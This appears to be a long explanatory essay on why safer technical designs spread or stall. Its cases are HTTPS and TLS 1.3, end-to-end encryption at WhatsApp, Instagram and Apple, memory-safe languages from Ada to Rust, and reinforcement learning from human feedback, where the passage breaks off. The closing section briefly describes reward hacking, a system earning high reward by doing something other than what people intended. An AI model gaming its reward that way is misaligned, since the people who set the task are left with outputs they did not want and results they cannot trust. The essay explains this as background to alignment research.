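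Progress almost stopped after 2020. Google therefore announced in October 2025 that, starting a year later, Chrome would ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public website. The change took effect on schedule, and *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on October 21, 2026 that it applied to all users by default. It also explained that people often overlooked the "Not secure" label, which appeared only after the browser had exposed their data.

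In a trial, the typical user saw less than one of the new warnings a week. The default does not cover private addresses, such as a home router's. Thousands of routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it.

### The banks and TLS 1.3

Older versions of TLS let the browser choose a secret and encrypt it with the website's permanent RSA key. Anyone who had the matching private key could record the traffic and decrypt it later. Banks and other large companies used this inside their own data centres, giving copies of the private key to equipment that monitored traffic for fraud, attacks and faults.

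A thief or a government with the key could do the same. The engineers designing TLS 1.3 therefore removed this method and relied mainly on Diffie-Hellman with new secret numbers for each connection. Once both sides have deleted those numbers, someone with the private key cannot decrypt old recordings, a property called forward secrecy.

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, a technology group for American financial companies, asked the IETF's working group to keep the RSA method. He warned that banks would otherwise be unable to monitor their own networks, which regulators expected them to do. The design was already well advanced, and members of the group refused. They pointed out that banks could go on using TLS 1.2 internally.

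Supporters of monitoring then made other proposals. One, which Matthew Green co-wrote in 2017, would have let a server reuse its secret Diffie-Hellman number and share it with monitoring equipment. Supporters said this was only for data centres. Opponents doubted it would stay there, because a browser could not easily detect whether a public website was doing the same for a government or an internet provider. The group could not agree in March 2018, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without the option.

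A few months later ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant along these lines called eTLS. It renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected that people would confuse it with TLS. Banks could therefore use a protocol that allowed monitoring, but it didn't carry the IETF's name and wasn't part of the standard that everyone else used.

The IETF had also stood firm in 1997, but browser makers ignored its rule on third-party cookies. On TLS 1.3, they agreed with the IETF. Eric Rescorla, who edited the standard, worked at Mozilla, and the banks could not make browser makers add an unwanted feature.

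### Why Google pushed for encryption

Google makes the most widely used browser and search engine, so it could pressure almost every website at once. It also had a lot to gain. Without encryption, internet providers could build profiles of their customers and insert their own advertisements into other companies' pages. HTTPS made both much harder, but Google could still collect data through its own code on those pages. Encryption also improved some of Google's products. When YouTube switched to HTTPS, the company found that many kinds of streaming error almost disappeared, because equipment on the network could no longer interfere with the videos.

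These benefits don't prove that Google acted for commercial reasons, and its engineers have consistently described the aim as protecting users. But Google did not have to choose between protecting users and its commercial interests, whereas with third-party cookies it did. Other advertising companies could still track people over HTTPS, so they had less reason to oppose it than they later had for opposing the Privacy Sandbox.

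Browser makers can use the same power on certificate authorities, since they decide which ones to trust. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, on March 15, 2027. Google is trying to speed up the web's move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Sites whose certificates depend on a P-256 key have just over three months to replace them, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

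## End-to-end encryption of messages and backups

HTTPS protects a message only until it reaches the company that runs the service. When Ana writes to Ben through a webmail site, her browser encrypts the email on its way to the provider's server. The server decrypts it and keeps a copy that the provider can read. With end-to-end encryption, Ana's device encrypts the message so that only Ben's device can decrypt it, and the server stores and delivers text that the provider cannot read. A backup of Ana's phone can likewise be encrypted with a key that the company holds or with one that only Ana holds.

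A company that can no longer read its users' messages has to rebuild or give up several features.

| Feature | When the server can read messages | With end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The server searches all stored messages | Each device searches the messages it holds |
| Spam filtering | The server scans the text | The company relies on senders' behaviour and users' reports |
| Advertising | The company can choose advertisements by what people write | The company has only other data, such as who writes to whom |
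| Account recovery | The company restores the messages once the user proves her identity | The user needs her own key, a PIN or another device |
| AI features | The server runs the AI model on the messages | The model runs on the device, or the user sends it the text |

Advertising is the only row in which the loss falls purely on the company. Users also want search, spam filters and account recovery, so a company can have honest reasons to keep its access to messages.

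### Why encrypted email stayed rare

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email end to end. Each user has a public key to give to other people and a private key to keep secret. If Ana encrypts a message with Ben's public key, only his private key can decrypt it. She can also sign the message with her own private key so Ben can check who wrote it.

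*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether ordinary people could use PGP 5.0, which had an attractive graphical interface. The twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each played a political campaign volunteer who had to sign and encrypt the candidate's secret itinerary and email it to five colleagues. Participants had 90 minutes and the manuals, and an experimenter playing the colleagues answered their emails.

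To succeed, a volunteer had to create a key pair, publish the public key, fetch the five colleagues' public keys, sign the message with her private key and encrypt it with the colleagues' keys. Wheeler (1999) reports in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, an account of Whitten's conference talk, that only four of the twelve volunteers sent correctly encrypted email. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of these believed that PGP had encrypted it automatically. Seven used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the result. Two of them corrected the mistake in time, after fairly explicit hints. Another volunteer created a key pair for each of his colleagues and none for himself.

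The study had only twelve volunteers, and writing to five colleagues is harder than writing to one friend. But the volunteers had been told to use encryption and had an hour and a half free of other tasks. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that people normally sit down to send email, not to manage their security, and may give up on security that annoys them. Mistakes are also hard to repair, because nobody can be sure who has read a secret once it has been sent unprotected.

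Webmail providers offered free accounts that worked in any browser. Google's Gmail, launched in 2004, came with a gigabyte of storage and fast search, and until 2017 Google scanned messages to choose advertisements. A provider that made money this way had little reason to offer end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented the scanning. PGP was also of little use to people whose contacts hadn't adopted it, since a user could not encrypt a message to anyone who had no key.

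Email is therefore a poor example of a safer design that worked but lost for commercial reasons. PGP worked for experts, but most of the volunteers tried to use it and failed, which fits Narayanan's warning about products that make people manage keys. More than fifteen years after the experiment, researchers still considered usable encrypted email an unsolved problem.

### WhatsApp switches it on for everyone

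On April 5, 2016, WhatsApp finished switching on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people. Its blog post *end-to-end encryption* told users that they did not "have to do a thing" beyond running the latest version. EFF estimated that hundreds of millions of people used end-to-end encryption for the first time that week.

WhatsApp used the Signal Protocol, which a small group called Open Whisper Systems had developed for its own messaging app. In outline, it works like this:

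1. When Ana and Ben install the app, each phone creates its own keys. It keeps the private ones and sends the public ones to WhatsApp's server.
2. When Ana first writes to Ben, her phone fetches his public keys and combines them with her private keys to calculate a shared secret. Ben's phone can be switched off at the time, because his public keys are already on the server.
3. Ana's phone uses the secret to make a key for the message, and makes a new key for each later one. The phones delete keys they have used, which gives old messages forward secrecy, as in TLS 1.3.
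4. The server passes on the encrypted message, and Ben's phone calculates the same key and decrypts it.

Ana and Ben never see a key. PGP users had to find the right keys and judge whether they were genuine, whereas WhatsApp's server supplies the keys automatically. Whoever controls the server could therefore give Ana a false key and read her messages. To check for this, Ana and Ben can compare the 60-digit security code that the app shows for their chat, either by reading it aloud or by scanning it. Users who never compare codes have to trust WhatsApp to supply the right keys.

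WhatsApp's changeover to end-to-end encryption took a year and covered seven kinds of phone, including BlackBerry and older Nokia models, according to *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016), by Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Open Whisper Systems. During that year, old and new versions of the app had to work together. Once Ana's app had learned that Ben's could encrypt, it refused to send him anything unencrypted, even if he went back to an old version. This blocked downgrade attacks like FREAK, which had pushed web browsers back to weaker encryption.

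WhatsApp could bring end-to-end encryption into wide use in a year, which PGP had not done in twenty-five, because it controlled the software on both the sender's and recipient's phones. It did not have to persuade anyone to adopt a standard or wait for other companies to move first. It also had less to lose than a webmail provider, since it did not show advertisements alongside chats. Its co-founder Jan Koum also cited a personal reason, having grown up in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely.

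### Messenger and Instagram

Facebook (now Meta), which has owned WhatsApp since 2014, made different decisions about its other two messaging services. Messenger offered end-to-end encryption as an option from 2016. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly committed the company to private, encrypted messaging. Meta began making encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023.

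To make end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, which had over a billion users, Meta's staff rebuilt the app's features "from the ground up", according to Crisan (2023) in *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger*. Users expect to find their old messages on a new phone, so Meta designed a system called Labyrinth to store message histories on its servers in encrypted form. Meta asked users to set up a PIN or another recovery method because it could no longer restore the messages for them. It also lost the ability to hand over readable messages when police demanded them. Fight for the Future (2023) welcomed this in *Meta finally listens to security and rights experts*, and credited the switch to default encryption partly to a campaign by dozens of rights groups.

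Instagram added end-to-end encryption as an option in 2023 but never made it the default. MacRumors' *PSA* (2026) reported that Meta quietly changed a help page in March 2026 to say that the option would disappear on May 8. A spokesperson explained that "very few people were opting in". Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* adds that the company advised anyone who wanted encryption to use WhatsApp. Since May 8, Instagram users have not been able to send end-to-end encrypted messages.

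Critics replied that Meta had caused the low use itself. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) points out that the option was off by default and missing in many regions. In *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (2026), the Spanish blogger Wicho published a screenshot of a Spanish account without the option. He called Meta's argument circular, because few people will use a feature that a company neither switches on nor promotes, and few will then object when the company removes it.

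The critics are right that low use under these conditions is weak evidence of what people want, though it doesn't show strong hidden demand either. Meta's history with Messenger is a better argument against its explanation, because encryption there was optional for seven years and the company responded by switching it on for everyone.

Sifaoui suggests two other motives. One is complying with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a new American law that requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. That requirement took effect eleven days after Instagram's change, but Sifaoui accepts that nobody has shown a connection, and WhatsApp kept its encryption. The other motive is money. In December 2025 Meta disclosed that it may use people's interactions with its AI tools in private conversations to target advertising. This policy covers interactions with the AI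 tools, so it isn't evidence that Meta reads ordinary messages to choose advertisements, but the company can now scan messages that encryption had hidden from it.

The two services also show that encryption is harder to remove when it is the default. According to Sifaoui, removing it from WhatsApp would be technically hard and politically unacceptable, whereas Meta removed it from Instagram with only a statement from a spokesperson.

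### Apple's backups

Apple's iMessage service encrypts messages end to end, but many iPhones also back up their contents to iCloud, Apple's online storage. For years Apple held the keys to those backups, so it could read the copies of iMessage and WhatsApp messages in them and give those copies to police, although it could not read the messages in transit.

According to six current and former FBI officials and Apple employees cited in *Apple dropped plan for encrypting backups after FBI complained* (Menn, 2020), Apple told the FBI in about 2017 that it planned to let users encrypt their backups end to end, mainly as a defence against hackers. FBI representatives objected in private that this would take away their best source of evidence against suspects with iPhones. By the following year Apple had dropped the plan and told the ten or so experts working on it to stop.

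Apple dropped the plan after the FBI objected, but the objection may not have been the reason, and Reuters could not determine what was. One former employee said the company's lawyers had stopped the plan because Apple did not want politicians to accuse it of protecting criminals, or to use it as an excuse for a law against encryption. A former FBI official thought the bureau's arguments had convinced Apple. Another former employee mentioned the risk that more customers would lock themselves out of their data.

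The FBI stood to lose substantial evidence. In the first half of 2019, American authorities used ordinary court papers to obtain backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases, covering about 6,000 accounts. But Google had already introduced a similar protection for Android backups in October 2018. Two people familiar with that project told Menn that Google had given governments no advance notice. So the design was feasible, and at least one large company judged that it could survive the political reaction.

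Apple finally released its own version, Advanced Data Protection, at the end of 2022. It extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data. Users have to switch it on, and must first set up a recovery key or name a trusted contact, because Apple cannot restore access for anyone who loses it. Lost passwords are far more common than police searches, so the risk of locking users out is a respectable reason to leave the feature off by default. But this default also means that Apple can open the backups of most people who never look at the setting.

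### The British order

In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a "technical capability notice", an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. Newspapers reported it the following month. According to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order covered the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world.

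In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain instead of building a way into encrypted accounts. This appears to have satisfied the order. Apple lists ten kinds of data that British users can no longer encrypt end to end, including backups, photos and notes. Another fifteen kinds, such as saved passwords and health records, are still end-to-end encrypted by default, as are iMessage and FaceTime calls. But when British users back up their iMessages to iCloud in the ordinary way, Apple gets a copy it can read, so the government gained access to many messages without any change to iMessage itself.

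The government reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued another that applied only to Britain. For almost two years it refused to confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the claim that confirming it would endanger national security. The judges have yet to decide whether the notice was lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

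The ruling has not changed anything for users. People in Britain who had switched the feature on before February 2025 still have it, because Apple cannot turn it off for them. They will eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep using their accounts, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that, as of late November, Apple had not set a deadline. The feature remains available in other countries.

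Commercial interest explains less here than it did with cookies. Apple had a commercial reason to offer the feature, because it sells devices and advertises their privacy, but a government made it stop. The option was also easy to withdraw, much like Instagram's, because Apple could close it to new users without breaking anything most customers relied on.

### Safer for whom

Governments do not accept that Apple's and WhatsApp's designs are safer. A British government spokesperson told Martin that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not be able to operate beyond the reach of the law. The spokesperson argued that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels, and that the same should apply online. In this view, the notice requires nothing new, since Apple had helped police with iCloud data for years.

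Supporters of encryption answer that a search warrant opens one suspect's home, while a notice of this kind weakens everybody's security. Hackers might steal any key that Apple can use for the police, and other governments might demand it. The weak export keys that FREAK exploited are some evidence for this. The comparison is imperfect, though. Apple has held the keys to ordinary backups for years, and most of its customers have accepted that risk, knowingly or not.

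The two sides also disagree about whether police access would work. Opponents often argue that criminals would move to another service once they knew police could read this one. Technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch. The FBI's success with iCloud supports this argument to some extent, since suspects kept using backups that Apple could open.

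Child protection is the hardest part of the argument. A service that can read messages can compare a code calculated from each image with codes from known abuse images. It can also look for adults who approach many children. Companies in the United States send what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Sifaoui cites press reports on documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. The documents show that Meta projected default encryption could cut its reports by around 65 percent, and that its head of content policy warned that Zuckerberg was making "gross misstatements" about how well the company could protect people on an encrypted service.

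The 65 percent figure is a projection, and it refers to reports, not children harmed or rescued. Sifaoui rightly adds that being able to see abuse is not the same as stopping it. But this answers little of the objection, because police can hardly stop abuse that nobody detects.

A better reply is that companies have other tools. Messenger lets people control who can write to them, and a user who reports a message sends Meta a readable copy. Children also benefit from privacy, as do people hiding from a violent partner or an oppressive government. In 2021 Apple tried to combine privacy with detecting abuse, planning for iPhones to check photos against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Critics objected that a government could order the company to add other pictures to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

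How well the alternatives work depends on the crime. A teenager being pressured for pictures by a stranger may want help and can report the chat. But when two abusers exchange photographs of a child, neither will report it, and the child is not in the conversation. The harm to that child is an externality of the more private design, which the child had no say in choosing.

The risk also varies between services. On WhatsApp people mostly write to contacts whose phone numbers they already have, while Instagram makes it easy for strangers to find each other. Instagram also has many young users, and *Meta launches messaging app for teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta is testing a separate app for their Instagram messages. A company could reasonably encrypt messages on a service like WhatsApp but not on one like Instagram. This difference in risk would have been a stronger defence of Meta's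 decision than the number of people who had found the setting.

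## Memory-safe programming languages

End-to-end encryption doesn't protect messages if an attacker can take over the phone that decrypts them. Attackers often do this by exploiting mistakes in how a program uses memory. Some programming languages offer memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it isn't allowed to use. Languages with some of this protection existed in the early 1960s, about ten years before C. But C and its successor C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer, became the usual languages for operating systems and browsers. Google has been moving Android away from C and C++ since about 2019.

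### Writing past the end

This fragment of C stores a user's name:

```c
struct account {
    char name[8];      /* room for 8 characters */
    char is_admin;     /* 0 means no */
};

struct account a;
a.is_admin = 0;
strcpy(a.name, input); /* copy what the user typed */
```

The program reserves eight bytes for the name, and the next byte, `is_admin`, records whether the user is an administrator. `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero that marks the end of the text, without checking whether they fit. "Ana" fits, but "Alexandra" has nine letters, so the last one overwrites `is_admin`. The computer stores "a" as the number 97, and C treats any number except zero as "yes", so the program now treats Alexandra as an administrator. The closing zero lands one byte further on, in memory that may belong to something else.

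This is a buffer overflow. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, can now add a check that stops some simple cases like this one, but they miss many others. With a longer input, an attacker can sometimes overwrite the data that controls what the program does next, and so run their own code. Reading past the end of a buffer is also dangerous. Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014, let attackers read memory beyond the end of a message, which put websites' private keys at risk.

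A language with bounds checks stores the length of each array (a row of items in memory) and compares every requested position with that length. If a program tries to write a ninth character into an eight-character array, the program stops with an error.

Bounds checks do not prevent another common fault, "use after free". Suppose a program deletes a chat message and frees the memory that held it, but keeps the address. Another part of the program then stores a password there. When the program tries to display the message, it displays the password. Java prevents this with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector uses processor time and memory, which makes it a poor fit for the lowest levels of an operating system.

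Rust, which was developed at Mozilla and reached version 1.0 in 2015, uses ownership rules instead. Each piece of data has one owner, and its memory is freed when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrow might outlast the owner. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs, so the checks don't slow it down. Programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly.

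### Customers who kept the checks

In the early 1960s the British computer scientist Tony Hoare designed a version of the language ALGOL 60 for the computer maker Elliott Brothers. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that this version checked every array position while a program ran. Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks to make finished programs faster. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often finished programs used invalid array positions. Hoare said that in any respectable branch of engineering, omitting such precautions "would have long been against the law".

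This is one man's memory of one company's customers. But the checks slowed their programs on 1960s hardware, so the customers had good reason to care about speed.

The US Department of Defense later tried to make a safer language compulsory. By a widely cited estimate, its systems used at least 450 languages and dialects in the 1970s, and it commissioned one new language, Ada, to replace most of them. Ada checked array positions by default, so it would have stopped Alexandra's ninth letter. It was not completely memory-safe, because a programmer who freed memory by hand could still leave a stale address behind. The department required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and for most of its other software in 1987.

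Hoare, who had advised the project, thought Ada far too complicated to be reliable. He begged his audience not to let anyone use it in its current state for nuclear power stations or missiles.

Later evidence was more favourable to Ada. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the department had asked for, described a study by Zeigler of a single project with more than a million lines each of Ada and C. The Ada code had 0.10 defects per thousand lines and the C code had 0.68. Ada needed about 16 percent more lines to do the same job, but after allowing for this, Zeigler still found that the C code had almost six times as many defects per feature and that the Ada code cost about a quarter less.

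According to the same review, most of the available data were patchy and hard to compare. Boeing, which used Ada for 60 percent of the systems on its 777 airliner, found no link between a system's language and the number of problems in it. Zeigler also thought design, testing and skilled staff mattered more than the language. The National Research Council concluded that Ada did produce more reliable software, but was less sure that it saved money.

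The Defense Department's requirement to use Ada was weakly enforced. A project that wanted to use another language needed a waiver, and the department had granted only 31 since 1992. Yet in 1994 Ada made up just a third of the mission-critical code written in general-purpose languages. C made up 22 percent, although it had never been on the approved list. No Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996).

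The review advised the department to keep the rule for weapons and similar software, but to drop it entirely if the department would not spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and training. The department dropped the rule in April 1997. *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997) told the armed services to choose languages on engineering grounds, with Ada as one candidate.

### Why C won

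Dennis Ritchie created C at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, and in 1973 he and his colleagues rewrote the Unix operating system in it. In *The Development of the C Language*, Ritchie (1993) called the success of Unix "the most important factor" in the success of C. Unix brought C to hundreds of thousands of people, and C's portability made Unix easy to move to new machines. C was also small enough for a simple compiler to translate, and its programs ran fast because its operations were close to those of real hardware.

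The first good Ada compilers arrived several years after the language, and even these were slow, unreliable and expensive. New processors usually got a C compiler first and often got an Ada compiler last. Database and networking software vendors supplied C interfaces, and Ada interfaces followed months or years later, often at a higher price.

Ada programmers were also scarce. The National Research Council cited an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of American professional programmers used the language. Only 6 of the 53 leading computer science departments taught it. In two newspapers' job advertisements, Ada made up less than 3 percent of the mentions of languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23 percent. An engineer could damage her career by learning Ada, even if she thought it was the best tool for a project.

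Ada's early failure was partly an engineering failure. In the early 1980s, the language was barely usable without a defence budget. By 1997, Ada compilers were as good as those for rival languages, and one was free, but existing code and trained staff had locked most of the industry into C and C++. The National Research Council thought that many companies probably chose those languages for the available tools and skills, even when their own technical evaluations favoured Ada.

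### "Worse is better"

Richard Gabriel, who had founded a company selling the language Lisp, offered a more general explanation in a 1990 talk. *The Rise of Worse is Better* contrasts designers who try to get everything right with designers who put a simple implementation first. His example was what happens when a user interrupts a program while the operating system is doing a long task for it. Designers at MIT wanted the system to back out neatly and restart the task later, without any effort from the program. Unix could return an error code, which every program had to check for before trying again. This made Unix easier to write but created more work for everyone who wrote programs for it. C makes a similar trade-off by leaving programmers to keep track of how long their text is.

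Gabriel argued that the simpler design spreads first because its makers finish it sooner and it runs on cheap machines. Programmers get used to giving up some safety for speed. Once the design is widely used, many people work on improving it, until it is almost as good as the one it beat.

Gabriel was never sure he believed this argument. He soon attacked it in *Worse is Better is Worse*, posing as his own childhood friend, Bourbaki. The essay objected that Unix had never competed with the better operating systems, which ran on the PDP-10, a computer at least five times as expensive as the ones that ran Unix. On the cheaper PDP-11, the main alternative was far worse than Unix. The essay also called the advice to aim for half of the right thing "corrosive". In *Is Worse Really Better?*, Gabriel replied under his own name that C++ would probably win for the reasons he had first given, a prospect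 he found "chilling". In 2000 he wrote two papers for the same conference panel, one on each side.

The objection Gabriel published under a pseudonym is a good one. It also applies to Ada, since C had a head start of several years and Ada's compilers came late. The weakest part of Gabriel's theory was its prediction that the winning software would be improved until it was almost right. People improved C and C++ for decades, but the memory faults remained. Ritchie gave one reason for this, which is that the definition of C describes the behaviour of arrays so specifically that a different treatment is hard to fit into the language.

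### The bill

In 2019 the Microsoft engineer Matt Miller said that around 70 percent of the company's security patches over the previous 12 years had fixed memory-safety bugs, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft*. The following year the Chromium project, which develops the code behind Chrome, gave the same figure for its own serious security bugs. About half of Chromium's memory-safety bugs were use-after-free faults.

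Both companies employed excellent programmers and had spent heavily on staff training, automatic tests that fed programs random input, and defences that made faults harder to exploit. Microsoft concluded in July 2019 that tools and guidance were "demonstrably not preventing" these flaws, whose share had hardly changed in over a decade. It called Rust the best available alternative to C and C++.

These percentages measure how common memory flaws are, and they probably understate the harm, because memory flaws tend to be more severe than others and easier to exploit remotely. Much of that harm falls on people whose phones or computers attackers break into, and they had no say in which language the software was written in.

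### How Android changed

Android's developers began moving new code to memory-safe languages such as Rust around 2019, when memory faults made up 76 percent of the system's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) reported that the share had fallen to 24 percent, and by November 2025 it was below 20 percent. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). These figures imply that other kinds of vulnerability rose from about 70 to about 114 a year as Android grew. Rust does not prevent most of those, but the total number of vulnerabilities still roughly halved.

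Google did not rewrite Android, and most of its code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. In the simulation Google published to explain the result, the amount of unsafe code even grew. The explanation is that people find and fix flaws over time, so most remaining flaws are in new or recently changed code. A 2022 study of open-source software found the same pattern.

Suppose a large C program contains 800 memory flaws, and its developers find and fix half of the remaining flaws every two years. The new code they write in those two years adds 400 flaws that are still there at the end if it is written in C, but almost none if it is written in Rust.

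| Year | Flaws if new code is in C | Flaws if new code is in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 200 |
| 6 | 800 | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | 50 |

The middle column resembles what happened at Microsoft, where constant repairs only kept pace with new mistakes. In the right-hand column, all the old C code is still there after eight years, but nobody is adding new flaws to it.

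Google assumed in its simulation that the average flaw lasts 2.5 years. If flaws disappear at a constant rate, their half-life is about 1.7 years (2.5 × ln 2), and new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes in the 2022 study, the ratio is 3.4. Rewriting the oldest code first would therefore usually be a poor use of money.

Researchers can measure only the lifetimes of flaws that somebody has found, so the half-life doesn't account for a flaw that has sat unnoticed for twenty years. The decay also depends on people continuing to look for flaws.

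### When safety stopped costing extra

Google chose Rust for security, but *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it unexpectedly made development faster too. In 2024, Google's developers rolled back (withdrew because of problems) Rust changes less than half as often as C++ changes. By 2025, they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size, and spent about 25 percent less time in review.

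Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages. But the work was not randomly assigned, and changing a tangled old C++ component may be riskier than writing a new component in any language, which could explain some of the gap.

The safety comparison has a similar weakness, since the Rust code is younger and people have had less time to find its flaws, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one known memory-safety flaw, a buffer overflow in unsafe code that the team caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically in Android's C and C++. Even if people had found only one in ten of the Rust flaws, the density would still be 500 times lower.

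Zeigler had reported lower costs for Ada thirty years earlier, but this did little to help Ada. One important difference is that Rust works alongside existing code, so a team could write its next component in Rust and keep everything else. Ada's early implementations assumed that everything on the machine was in Ada. Google has concentrated on making Rust work smoothly with C++ and Android's other languages, and in 2024 it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this purpose. Google also controlled the Android platform and employed the people writing much of its new code, so it could pay for training and wait for the benefit.

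### The case for keeping C++

Defenders of C++, including its creator Bjarne Stroustrup, object when critics speak of "C/C++" as if it were one language. Modern C++ has containers that keep track of their own length and pointers that free memory automatically, and a programmer who used them would not write Alexandra's bug. The defenders also argue that compilers could enforce such habits, that the world cannot replace billions of lines of working code, and that memory safety is only one kind of safety.

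Android's record partly supports them. Memory flaws in Android fell faster than Google's simulation predicted, and Google thinks this may be because it was also working on the old C and C++ code. The Rust overflow would have been harmless even if it had reached users, because Android's memory allocator, an older kind of defence, blocked it. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, which an operating system cannot do without.

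The defence of C++ is weakest on enforcement. C++ programmers have had safer containers for decades, yet the share of Microsoft's vulnerabilities that are memory flaws barely moved. Good habits help only if everyone on a project follows them all the time, whereas Rust makes safe behaviour the default and requires programmers to mark the exceptions. A version of C++ whose compiler rejected unsafe code unless the programmer explicitly allowed it would answer most of this objection, but it would also reject much existing C++ code.

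### Advice and liability

American policy since Ada has relied on persuasion. In 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners abroad urged software makers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages. Later guidance gave them until January 1, 2026 to do so, but companies that ignore this advice face no penalty.

The European Union holds producers responsible for the security of their products without prescribing a programming language. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of most products that contain software to design them securely, release them without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting took effect in September 2026, and most other duties follow in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

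A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Someone who suffers injury, property damage or loss of personal data because of a defective program will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Businesses cannot use it to recover their own losses. Both laws move some of the cost of bad software to the companies that could have prevented it, as American law did with banks that run cash machines. Liability also leaves a company free to use C++ if it can make C++ safe, whereas a requirement to use a particular language, like the Pentagon's, can outlive the reasons for it.

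### AI and the old code

AI systems can now search old C programs for flaws and do much of the work of translating them. Faster searching shortens the half-life. If developers in the earlier example found half of the remaining flaws every year, the program whose new code was in Rust would have 50 flaws after four years instead of 200. The program whose new code was in C would also improve, but would level off at about 400 because new flaws would keep arriving. It becomes more urgent to stop adding flaws, because attackers can search the same code and need only one flaw that is still unpatched on some devices.

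Automated translation could weaken the strongest reason for staying with C, which is how much C code already exists. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme to automate the conversion of C to Rust. The hard part is inferring what the original programmer never wrote down, such as an array's length or which part of the program should free its memory. Copying C's pointers directly into unsafe Rust keeps most of the danger. Even a good translation can introduce new errors into code tested by years of use, so the best candidates are components that handle files from untrusted sources. Chromium has already replaced its C and C++ code for reading PNG images and web fonts with Rust, without AI translation.

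## Learning from human feedback and the alignment methods that were not adopted

Rust spread through Android partly because it made development faster as well as safer. The most widely used alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has a similar history. It trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Safety researchers proposed it in 2017 to get AI systems to do what people want. Five years later OpenAI found that it made language models far more useful, and the other leading AI companies adopted it too. Around the time they proposed RLHF, some of these researchers also proposed other methods that never became standard.

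### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. This works well in a game that keeps score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly. If the formula only roughly matches what people want, the system may earn a high reward by doing something else. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to wider fears about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. They proposed learning the reward from human judgments, using three processes that run at the same time:

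1. The system practises a task and tries to earn as much reward as it can. A second network, the reward model, supplies the rewards.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the person's choices.

If the reward model gives clips A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that the person will choose A with probability

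P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. As with chess ratings, only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73 percent. With a difference of 3, it is 95 percent.

The training error for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that choice. In the first case, the error is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training reduces the total error, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

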